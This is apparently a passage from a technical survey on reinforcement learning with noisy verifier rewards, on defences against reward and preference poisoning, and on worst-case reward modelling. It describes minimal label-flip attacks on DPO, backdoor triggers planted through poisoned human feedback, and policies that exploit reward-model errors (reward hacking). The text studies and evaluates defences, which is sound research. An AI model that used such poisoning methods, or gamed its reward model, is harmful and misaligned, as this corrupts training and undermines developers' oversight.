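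The first two rows below come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The other rows are measurements from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026), which turned the scores of three reward models into yes-or-no verdicts.

| Verifier | Task | $\rho_0$ | $\rho_1$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
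| Language model as verifier | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Grade-school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the last three false-positive rates could be too low.

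Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers miss an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% in general science. Results also depend on the settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Code tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. The original tests of one programming benchmark accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger test suite rejected, although inspection found that only about half of these were wrong.

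### The correction for a yes-or-no verifier

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the matrix inverse to a verifier. With $\tilde{r}$ for the observed reward, their backward correction is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, an observed reward of 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$, and an observed reward of 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$. The verifier accepts a correct response 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$. For a wrong response, the average is $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$.

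Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the update by $\rho_1$ for an accepted response and by $\rho_1 - 1$ for a rejected one, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. These weights average 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works by making wrong responses less likely.

### Why GRPO cancels it

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a group has observed rewards (1, 1, 0, 0):

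| Reward used | Values | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Backward correction | 1.286, 1.286, −0.143, −0.143 | 0.571 | 0.714 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Forward weights | 0.2, 0.2, −0.8, −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The update is the same in all three cases. Any correction of the form $a\tilde{r} + b$ with $a > 0$ has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes $b$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both point this out and change GRPO to avoid it.

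For the backward correction, Cai and colleagues subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group, then divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they use the weights as advantages without subtracting a group average. El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward formula and subtract the group mean. They then divide either by 1, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards.

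### The uncorrected gradient already points the right way

Let $G = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the score function, the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. It averages to zero over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If the error rates are constant, the expected observed reward for a response with true reward $r^*$ is $\rho_0 + c\, r^*$. The expected gradient without any correction is therefore

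$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}\, G] = \rho_0\, \mathbb{E}[G] + c\, \mathbb{E}[r^* G] = c\, \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)$$

As long as $c$ is positive, the errors shorten the gradient but don't change its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a phase transition governed by $c$. According to Gupta and Joshi, theory predicts slower learning when $c > 0$, no learning when $c = 0$ and collapse when $c < 0$. They also report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, which this calculation doesn't predict.

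The forward correction's weights equal $\tilde{r} - (1-\rho_1)$, the observed reward minus a constant. The derivation also shows that subtracting any other constant would give the same expected gradient, so you don't need to know the false-negative rate to get the direction right.

With GRPO's usual standardisation, the gradient for each prompt keeps its direction too, but El Mansouri and colleagues show that it shrinks by a factor of $c\,\sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. This may explain why false positives and false negatives can do unequal harm. In code experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with $c = 0.3$ ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and at 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. For a prompt that the policy answers correctly 10% of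 the time, the formula gives a factor of 0.27 when the false positive rate $\rho_0$ is 0.1 and the false negative rate $\rho_1$ is 0.6, but 0.19 when the two rates are swapped.

### What the correction changes

After subtraction of the group mean, the backward correction gives

$$\hat{r}_i - \operatorname{mean}(\hat{r}) = \frac{\tilde{r}_i - \operatorname{mean}(\tilde{r})}{c}$$

The corrected advantage is the uncorrected advantage multiplied by $1/c$, which is 1.43 in the example. The ratio is the same if we subtract the average of the other responses instead of the average of the whole group.

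The scale matters if training also has a KL penalty, because the errors shrink the reward but not the penalty. Maximising $c\,r^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ has the same solution as maximising $r^* - (\beta/c)\,\mathrm{KL}$, so random errors act like a stronger penalty. The optimal policy then suppresses wrong responses by a factor of $e^{c/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.7$ is about 1,100 instead of about 22,000. El Mansouri and colleagues likewise prove that noisy training under a fixed penalty settles at a lower success rate. Dividing the rewards by $c$ fixes this, but so does multiplying $\beta$ by $c$.

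Dividing by $c$ enlarges the random errors as much as the signal, so the correction doesn't reduce the noise. For the code reward model, where $c = 0.24$, it increases the variance of the rewards about 18-fold. Only more samples or a better verifier can supply the missing information.

Cai and colleagues say that the forward correction avoids this inflation, but its fixed constant can add variance. If the policy is right 30% of the time and the verifier has the error rates from the example, the mean squared advantage is about 0.45 with the forward weights and 0.21 with ordinary mean subtraction, although both give the same expected gradient. The constant can still affect real training, where groups are small and clipping limits the updates.

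### Why the shift matters more in control

The correction has a larger effect in tasks where the policy influences how many rewards it receives. CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. Wang and colleagues flipped some of these rewards to −1. If a share $e$ of rewards is flipped, the average reward per step is $1 - 2e$. At $e = 0.7$, that is −0.4, so the policy with the best observed return drops the pole as fast as possible.

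Without the correction, five algorithms did badly at this noise level, with average scores between 12 and 57. With the correction and known error rates, their averages were between 87 and 195. The correction replaces an observed +1 with 5.67 and leaves an observed −1 unchanged, which restores an average reward of +1 per step.

When a language model gets a single score per response, a constant shift adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the expected gradient. The shift can matter when a verifier scores each reasoning step separately, because a policy could collect undeserved rewards by adding wrong steps. Cai and colleagues describe how to apply the backward correction to step-by-step rewards, which seems a more promising use of it than correcting a single final score.

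### Experiments on language models

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With artificial errors at $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, both corrections came close to training on clean rewards. To test real errors, they used a rule-based checker and sent a random 10% of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model that looks for correct answers among them. These appeals reverse some wrong rejections and also supply the estimate of $\rho_1$. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was:

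| Model | Rule-based rewards | Language model as judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over rule-based rewards. But when models had eight attempts at each problem, two of the four corrected models did slightly worse than their rule-based counterparts.

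Some of the effects are too large for a change of scale to explain. After training with artificial errors and no correction, Llama's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the corrected versions kept their original scores. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so multiplying the rewards by 1.43 should have made little difference to the final policy. The corrected versions also drop GRPO's standardisation, which may account for part of the benefit.

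El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward formula with Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics. With artificial errors, the accuracies were:

| Model (accuracy with clean rewards) | $\rho_0$, $\rho_1$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B (74.3%) | 0.1, 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| | 0.3, 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| | 0.4, 0.5 | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (65.7%) | 0.1, 0.2 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
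| | 0.3, 0.4 | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| | 0.4, 0.5 | 35.0% | 38.5% |

With real reward models, 20% of the training data was set aside to estimate the error rates. The correction then improved results by 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 points in code.

In one row, the corrected Llama model beats the one trained on clean rewards by more than five points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser. A simpler explanation is that the clean run's rewards were too small relative to its KL penalty, so multiplying them by 1.43 would have helped that run too. An uncorrected run with $\beta$ multiplied by $c$ would test this.

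Another of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. They ran GRPO with the corrected rewards and the ordinary standardisation, which by their own argument should produce the same update as no correction. But accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If two equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, most of the gains with real reward models could be due to chance, though they interpret the fall as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary. Gupta and Joshi add that the training omitted PPO's clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

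### Errors that depend on content

The derivations assume that, among correct responses and among incorrect ones, the verifier's errors don't depend on the response's content. Real errors often depend on format or wording. Cai and colleagues show that the update then contains an additional term, the covariance between the error and the score function. As a result, training reinforces whatever features tend to cause false acceptances.

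Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses, 5% of ordinary wrong ones, and 95% of wrong ones that open with a certain phrase. Wrong responses with that phrase then get a higher average reward than correct ones. Both corrections are increasing linear functions of the observed reward, so neither can change which response gets the higher average. Dividing by $c$ enlarges the unwanted term along with the signal. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Errors chosen by an attacker violate the assumption of random errors just as badly.

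Cai and colleagues tested a milder case, with $\rho_0$ set to 0.2 for every answer format and $\rho_1$ set to 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the format. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Correct answers still earned more on average than wrong ones in every format (at least 0.55 compared with 0.2), so the test doesn't cover the harder case above.

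Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, half of which had an incorrect reference answer taken from the model's own mistakes. For these problems, the verifier rejects every correct response, so $\rho_1 = 1$ and $c = -\rho_0$, which is never positive. Even when given the true overall error rates, the forward correction did not consistently beat plain GRPO. All five algorithms they tested, including the forward correction, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than GRPO trained on clean data.

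They found the same with human errors. They had to fix 372 of 600 examples of translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the fixed ones.

A correction with a separate error rate for each problem would change how much each problem counts in the update, not just rescale the whole update. For one verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the false-negative rate was 49% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If that verifier made no other errors, training without standardisation would give the hard problems only about half their proper weight, and a correction using each problem's own rate could fix this. El Mansouri and colleagues allow for such rates in their theory but use a single pair in their experiments. Estimating separate rates would require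 a second verifier that is reliable on the problems where the first one fails.

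## Do defences against poisoned rewards carry over to poisoned preferences?

An attacker chooses errors for their effect on the policy, so corrections for random reward errors offer little protection and can help the attacker. Classic reinforcement learning has separate defences against deliberate poisoning, which rely on knowing something about the attacker's aim or budget. Researchers have since designed similar defences for human comparisons. Some of these have proofs, but the proofs apply to simplified models, and the tests against deliberate attacks described here used grid worlds and linear models, not language models.

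### How much an attacker has to change

A learner with no defence can still be safe if the attacker can change each reward only slightly. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out how small those changes must be for Q-learning to be safe. They were already thinking about chatbots, and mention Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release.

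In their model, the attacker watches every step and adds any amount between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ to the reward. The learner's value estimates then eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values. Two actions can swap places only if their values are less than twice that distance apart, so the attack fails if

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, g_{\min}$$

where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. The attacker can impose a target policy if $\Delta > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\, g_{\max}$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative.

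Suppose all these gaps equal 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner is safe if the attacker can change each reward by less than 0.005, and the attacker succeeds if they can change it by more than 0.995. The wide range between these limits is undecided. At $\gamma = 0$, which is equivalent to treating a whole response as one action, both limits are 0.5. An attacker can then reverse the order of two responses by lowering the reward of the better one by slightly more than half the gap and raising the reward of the worse one by the same amount.

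The result is therefore sharper for text than for control, but it doesn't protect a language model. The proof requires the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly, and a language model will never try most responses even once. Someone attacking RLHF also doesn't add a fixed amount to a reward.

### Working back to the true reward

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who may change the rewards by any amount but wants to change them as little as possible. The attacker starts from the true reward function $\overline{R}$ and hands the learner the solution $\widehat{R}$ of

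$$\min_R \|R - \overline{R}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi_\dagger}(R) \ge \rho^{\pi}(R) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other deterministic policy } \pi$$

Here $\pi_\dagger$ is the attacker's target policy, $\rho$ is the expected discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the target must outperform other policies. A learner without a defence adopts $\pi_\dagger$, which can be arbitrarily bad under the true rewards.

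The attacker's thrift leaves a trace. It never pushes an alternative further down than necessary, so the alternatives it had to push down end up exactly $\epsilon$ below the target. The defender can't see $\overline{R}$, but it can work out which reward functions this attack would have turned into $\widehat{R}$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\max_\pi \min_R \rho^\pi(R) \quad \text{over all } R \text{ that the attack turns into } \widehat{R}$$

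One example is a problem with one state and two actions, where A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The attacker makes B win by 0.1 with the smallest possible change, lowering A's reward to 0.45 and raising B's to 0.55. The defender sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and concludes that A may really be worth $0.45 + \alpha$ and B $0.55 - \alpha$, for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. If it chose B more often than A, a large $\alpha$ could make its score very low. If it chooses each action half of the time, $\alpha$ cancels and the score is always 0.5. The score would be 0 without the defence and 1 without the attack.

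The general guarantee has the same form. The true score of any policy equals its score under the poisoned rewards plus a sum of terms $\alpha_i \Gamma_i(\pi)$, one for each suspicious alternative. The $\alpha_i$ are unknown but never negative, and the defence keeps every $\Gamma_i(\pi)$ from being negative. Hence

$$\rho^{\pi_D}(\overline{R}) \ge \rho^{\pi_D}(\widehat{R})$$

so the defended policy $\pi_D$ does at least as well in reality as it appears to do on the poisoned rewards.

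The defender also has to assume an upper limit on $\epsilon$. If the limit is too low, the defence does nothing. In the example, a defender who expects margins of at most 0.05 takes the gap of 0.1 as genuine and chooses B. If nobody has attacked and the true rewards are 0.45 and 0.55, a defender with a high limit still splits its choices and gets 0.5 instead of 0.55. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it, though this requires a larger change to the rewards.

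The guarantee depends even more on the attacker keeping its changes to the rewards small in exactly the way the defence assumes. Suppose the attacker leaves A at 1 and raises B to 1.1. The gap is again 0.1, so the defender splits its choices and calculates a guaranteed score of 1.05, but the true score is 0.5.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence in environments with 9 and 18 states. In the smaller one, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. The defence clearly improved on the attacker's policy in both environments whenever the assumed limit was high enough. Random noise added after the attack made the defence less effective, because it blurs the exact gaps the defence relies on.

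The method needs a finite list of states and a known transition rule. For text, the transition rule is known exactly, but there are far too many states to list. Banihashem and colleagues leave problems of that size to future work.

### Learning how suspicious to be

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can learn what margin to assume. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the attacker chooses a margin and poisons the rewards, and the defender chooses an assumed margin from $D$ options and calculates a policy. The defender then learns its policy's true score, and the attacker sees the defender's policy and the defender's strategy for choosing margins. Both use what they learned to adapt their choices for the next round.

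The defender uses Exp3, an established algorithm that makes options more likely after they have done well. Its regret is the total score it loses compared with the best single option in hindsight, and this is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T D \ln D}$$

With 10,000 rounds and 20 options, this expression is about 774, or 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring a constant factor. The average loss shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. If the rewards come from a fixed distribution and the defender also learns the true reward function and the attacker's strategy after each round, a second algorithm has lower regret, of order $\log T$, against an attacker who never changes strategy.

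A defender needs to know the attack method. Nika and colleagues proved that a defender who doesn't, or who ignores the poisoned rewards and learns only from past rounds, can lose a constant amount per round forever. Their experiments used three small synthetic environments.

The repeated game fits commercial RLHF fairly well, because developers keep collecting comparisons and retraining. However, the true score is difficult to obtain after each round. A developer could use a trusted evaluation, but only if the attack affects its results.

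### What changes with comparisons

Comparisons give an attacker less control than numerical rewards in one respect. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 73 prefer the first, so the responses' Bradley-Terry scores differ by about 1. If an attacker flips ten of those 73 votes, the gap falls to 0.53. Reversing the order takes 24 flips, whereas an attacker who can change a numerical reward without limit can reverse it by altering one number.

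Each pair of responses usually has only a few votes. The reward model, or the policy itself in DPO, generalises from these pairs to all the others. An attacker can therefore flip comparisons between responses with similar features to promote a response that no annotator saw.

The attacker's aim may also differ. The classic attacker wants to change the policy everywhere, or at least in chosen states that the learner visits, while an attacker on a language model may prefer a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) lists several experimental studies of poisoned preferences, including one in which Rando and Tramèr planted universal jailbreak backdoors through human feedback. Another group's benchmark, PoisonBench, assesses how vulnerable language models are to poisoned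 data.

Guarantees about average return offer little protection against backdoors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a proof that poisoning lowers the average by at most 0.01 still allows complete failure on 1% of prompts, and a trigger phrase would normally appear in far fewer prompts than that. The online defence has the same weakness, because a poisoned policy will score well on a trusted evaluation that doesn't contain the trigger.

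### Choosing which comparisons to flip

The most direct counterpart of the classic attack flips as few comparisons as possible to make DPO learn a target policy. Yang and colleagues analysed this attack for log-linear policies, where the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$. The features $\psi$ are fixed vectors of length at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

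In this model, flipping comparison $i$ changes the gradient of the DPO loss by a vector $v_i$, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the features of the two responses. This vector doesn't depend on the weights, so the attacker can calculate every flip's effect before training starts. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. The attack succeeds if and only if the chosen vectors add up to $-g^\dagger$, because the gradient of the poisoned loss is then zero at the target policy. Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, but approximate searches are fast.

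No $v_i$ is longer than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

flips. The loss is a sum over all comparisons. If a developer collects ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, $g^\dagger$ grows about tenfold, and so does this minimum. The attacker therefore needs a certain share of the data instead of a fixed number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues report that Nika and others found a similar linear relationship in 2025 for attackers who add fabricated comparisons.

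A backdoor may be an exception. Honest comparisons that never contain the trigger don't counteract what the model learns about it from poisoned ones. In the log-linear model, only the regularisation term would do so, and that term doesn't grow with the amount of data. Real networks share weights between features, so the trigger is less cleanly separated from other features, but the linear relationship still offers little reassurance about triggers.

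Yang and colleagues also give conditions that rule out any successful attack with $K$ flips. One of them is

$$\big(\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker tolerates, $B$ is the length of the longest $v_i$, and $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity, in absolute value, between any two of them. With $B = 1$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $K = 10$, the right-hand side is 28, so ten flips can't produce any target for which $\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon$ exceeds 5.3. Adding up the lengths alone would give a limit of 10. The improvement disappears if the dataset contains even one near-duplicate pair of comparisons, since $\mu$ is then close to 1. The condition also concerns one particular target, and a defender usually doesn't know which one the attacker has in mind.

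A test with real data used 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The target was the policy that resulted from flipping seven of them. Both search methods recovered all seven flips, one of them in about 0.14 milliseconds. The retrained policy was 0.012 away from the target and 0.224 away from the clean policy. This shows that the search works when a solution exists, but the test was built to have one, and an attacker's arbitrary target may not.

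The attack carries over fairly directly from rewards to comparisons, but the defence of Banihashem and colleagues has no obvious equivalent. It depends on alternatives that are exactly $\epsilon$ below the target. A successful set of flipped comparisons leaves a policy with zero gradient on the poisoned data, but ordinary training on clean data also leaves a zero gradient, so this doesn't distinguish poisoned data from clean data.

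### A correction that strengthens the attack

Chowdhury and others proposed a version of DPO in 2024 that corrects for a known rate of random flips. If each label is wrong with probability $q$, the corrected loss for a comparison is

$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{(1-q)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - q\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2q}$$

where $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss with $y_w$ recorded as the preferred response. On average over the random flips, $\hat{\ell}$ equals the loss on the true label. This is the same idea as the backward correction for verifier rewards, and DPO has no group standardisation to cancel it.

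However, an attacker's flip also changes the corrected loss by more than it changes the ordinary one. Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the formula changes $\hat{\ell}$ by

$$\frac{\ell(y_l, y_w) - \ell(y_w, y_l)}{1-2q}$$

which at $q = 0.3$ is 2.5 times the change in the uncorrected loss. The correction assumes that random flips have weakened the signal, and it strengthens what remains. If an attacker has chosen the flips so that they all push in one direction, it strengthens that push as well.

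Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show how much this matters with experiments in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of which had flipped labels. The features came from a small, frozen text-embedding model, so they did not train a language model. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns on clean data, so lower is better. In the first column, the defences that need a flip rate or a budget were given the correct value, zero.

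| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for the flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, a method for distribution shift | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

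The corrected loss is the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, although it had the correct flip rate in both cases. A developer who uses it has to be confident that the errors are accidental.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

Yang and colleagues designed trimming to defend against deliberate flips. Trimming ranks the $N$ comparisons by the length of $v_i$, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$, removes the top $K$, and trains on the rest, without trying to identify which labels were flipped. The defender can calculate these lengths from the poisoned data because flipping a label doesn't change the length of $v_i$. $K$ must be at least the number of flips. A softer version gives the top $K$ less weight instead of removing them.

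They proved that, whichever $K$ comparisons the attacker flips, the gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} + K s_{(K+1)}\right) + \frac{K}{N-K}\, s_{(K+1)}$$

The first part covers the information lost by trimming, and the second covers flips among the remaining comparisons. If training also stays within a bounded region, the final weights differ from the clean weights by at most this amount divided by $\mu_G$, which measures how strongly the loss curves.

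The bound is valid, but it gives no reason to trim. For ordinary DPO, each flip shifts the average gradient by $v_i/N$, so the worst-case shift is at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}$, which is only the first term of the trimmed bound. If every $s_{(j)}$ equals 1 and the attacker flips 30% of the data, the limit is 0.3 without trimming and about 1.03 with it. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter bound, but calculating it requires the clean labels, and they say their theorems don't rank the methods.

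The experiments support this reading. Trimming works very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that trimming removes. Against targeted flips, which weren't designed to get around trimming, it did slightly worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and threw away many informative clean ones.

Against targeted flips, most of the protection came from the penalty, which keeps the weights close to those of the reference policy. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only to 0.118. The KL penalty in RLHF plays a similar role, but some recent training methods leave it out. The flat results for WDPO call for some caution because its policy differs from the clean one by almost as much without an attack as with one. A policy that learns less from the labels is harder to poison, but it also benefits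 less from honest labels.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a 30% attack is a stress test, and they repeated the targeted attack with smaller budgets on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. At 5%, which seems more realistic, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. On UltraFeedback, for example, the divergence was 0.024 for trimming with the penalty and 0.010 for DPO. At 30%, the order was reversed, with 0.030 for trimming with the penalty and 0.071 for DPO.

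They also tested how a defender should choose $K$ when the true share of flips is 20%. In eight of nine runs, trimming without the penalty worked best when it removed nothing, judged by comparison with the clean policy, which no real defender has.

For a language model, the effect of flipping a preference label depends on the current weights, so the ranking would change during training. The proof also relies on the loss being convex, which it isn't for a language model. Yang and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies.

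### Asking the same question many times

Online RLHF, which collects comparisons during training, allows another defence: ask again. The method in Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference $m$ times and turns the share of wins, $\bar{o}$, into a reward by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. The attacker can flip at most $C$ of the $m$ answers, and the defender knows $C$. The defence raises the share of wins to

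$$o' = \bar{o} + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1 - \bar{o})$$

to encourage the learner to keep exploring behaviours that the attacker may have made look bad.

Suppose $m = 100$ and $C = 10$. If a good behaviour would win 60 comparisons without an attack and the attacker flips ten of them, its share falls to 0.50 and the defence raises it to 0.545. But the attacker could instead flip ten comparisons in favour of a bad behaviour that would otherwise win 40. Its share rises to 0.50, and the defence then raises it to 0.545, even further from the true value of 0.40. The adjustment is the same in both cases, so the protection has to come from making $m$ very large compared with $C$.

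The theorem confirms this. It promises a policy close to the best one, with high probability, if $m$ is large enough for ordinary learning and also satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{32\, C \sqrt{d}}{\alpha\, \epsilon_0}$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities, and $\epsilon_0$ sets the accuracy. The test used a grid world of 11 by 11 squares, with $d = 605$, $\alpha = 0.196$ and $\epsilon_0 = 0.0025$. With these values, the attacker may flip at most one answer in about 1.6 million.

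Yang and colleagues set the test exactly at this limit, with about 8 trillion simulated answers for each behaviour, of which the attacker could flip about 5 million. The defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an undefended learner without an attacker. They don't report how the undefended learner does against this very weak attacker, but plain averaging would almost certainly have been enough.

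If a developer has many independent annotators, asking many of them to compare the same pair of responses is still a sensible precaution, because one dishonest annotator then controls only a small share of the votes. It helps much less if the attacker controls many accounts or writes the prompts and responses that honest annotators compare.

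## Can worst-case reward modelling stop reward hacking?

A reward model contains errors even if every annotator is honest, and in reward hacking the policy itself acts as the attacker by exploiting them. Robust optimisation is a general defence that trains the policy to do well under the worst reward function that could plausibly be the true one. The KL penalty already does this in a limited way. Newer methods target the reward model's weak points more precisely, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from judgements made by other models rather than by people.

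### Maximising the worst case

Instead of trusting a single reward function, a developer can define a set $\mathcal{R}$ of plausible ones and look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r' \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r'(x,y)\right]$$

Banihashem and colleagues' defence against poisoned rewards has the same form. Their set contains the reward functions that an attacker could have altered to produce the poisoned one, while in worst-case reward modelling the set contains those consistent with the human comparisons. A set that is too small may leave out the true reward, while one that is too large makes every response look bad in the worst case, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

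### The KL penalty as a hidden adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that a KL penalty already solves a problem of this kind. Treat a whole response as one action, and let an imagined adversary subtract an amount $\Delta(x,y)$ from each response's reward. Then, in the notation of RLHF,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_{\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta(x,y)/\beta} \le 1$$

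The right-hand side is the dual form of the penalised objective. It follows from Jensen's inequality, which gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]}{\beta} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{\pi}\right] \le \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\Delta/\beta} \le 0$$

So no permitted adversary can lower the expected reward by more than $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The adversary reaches this limit with $\Delta = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which lowers the reward of responses that training has made more likely and raises the reward of those it has made less likely.

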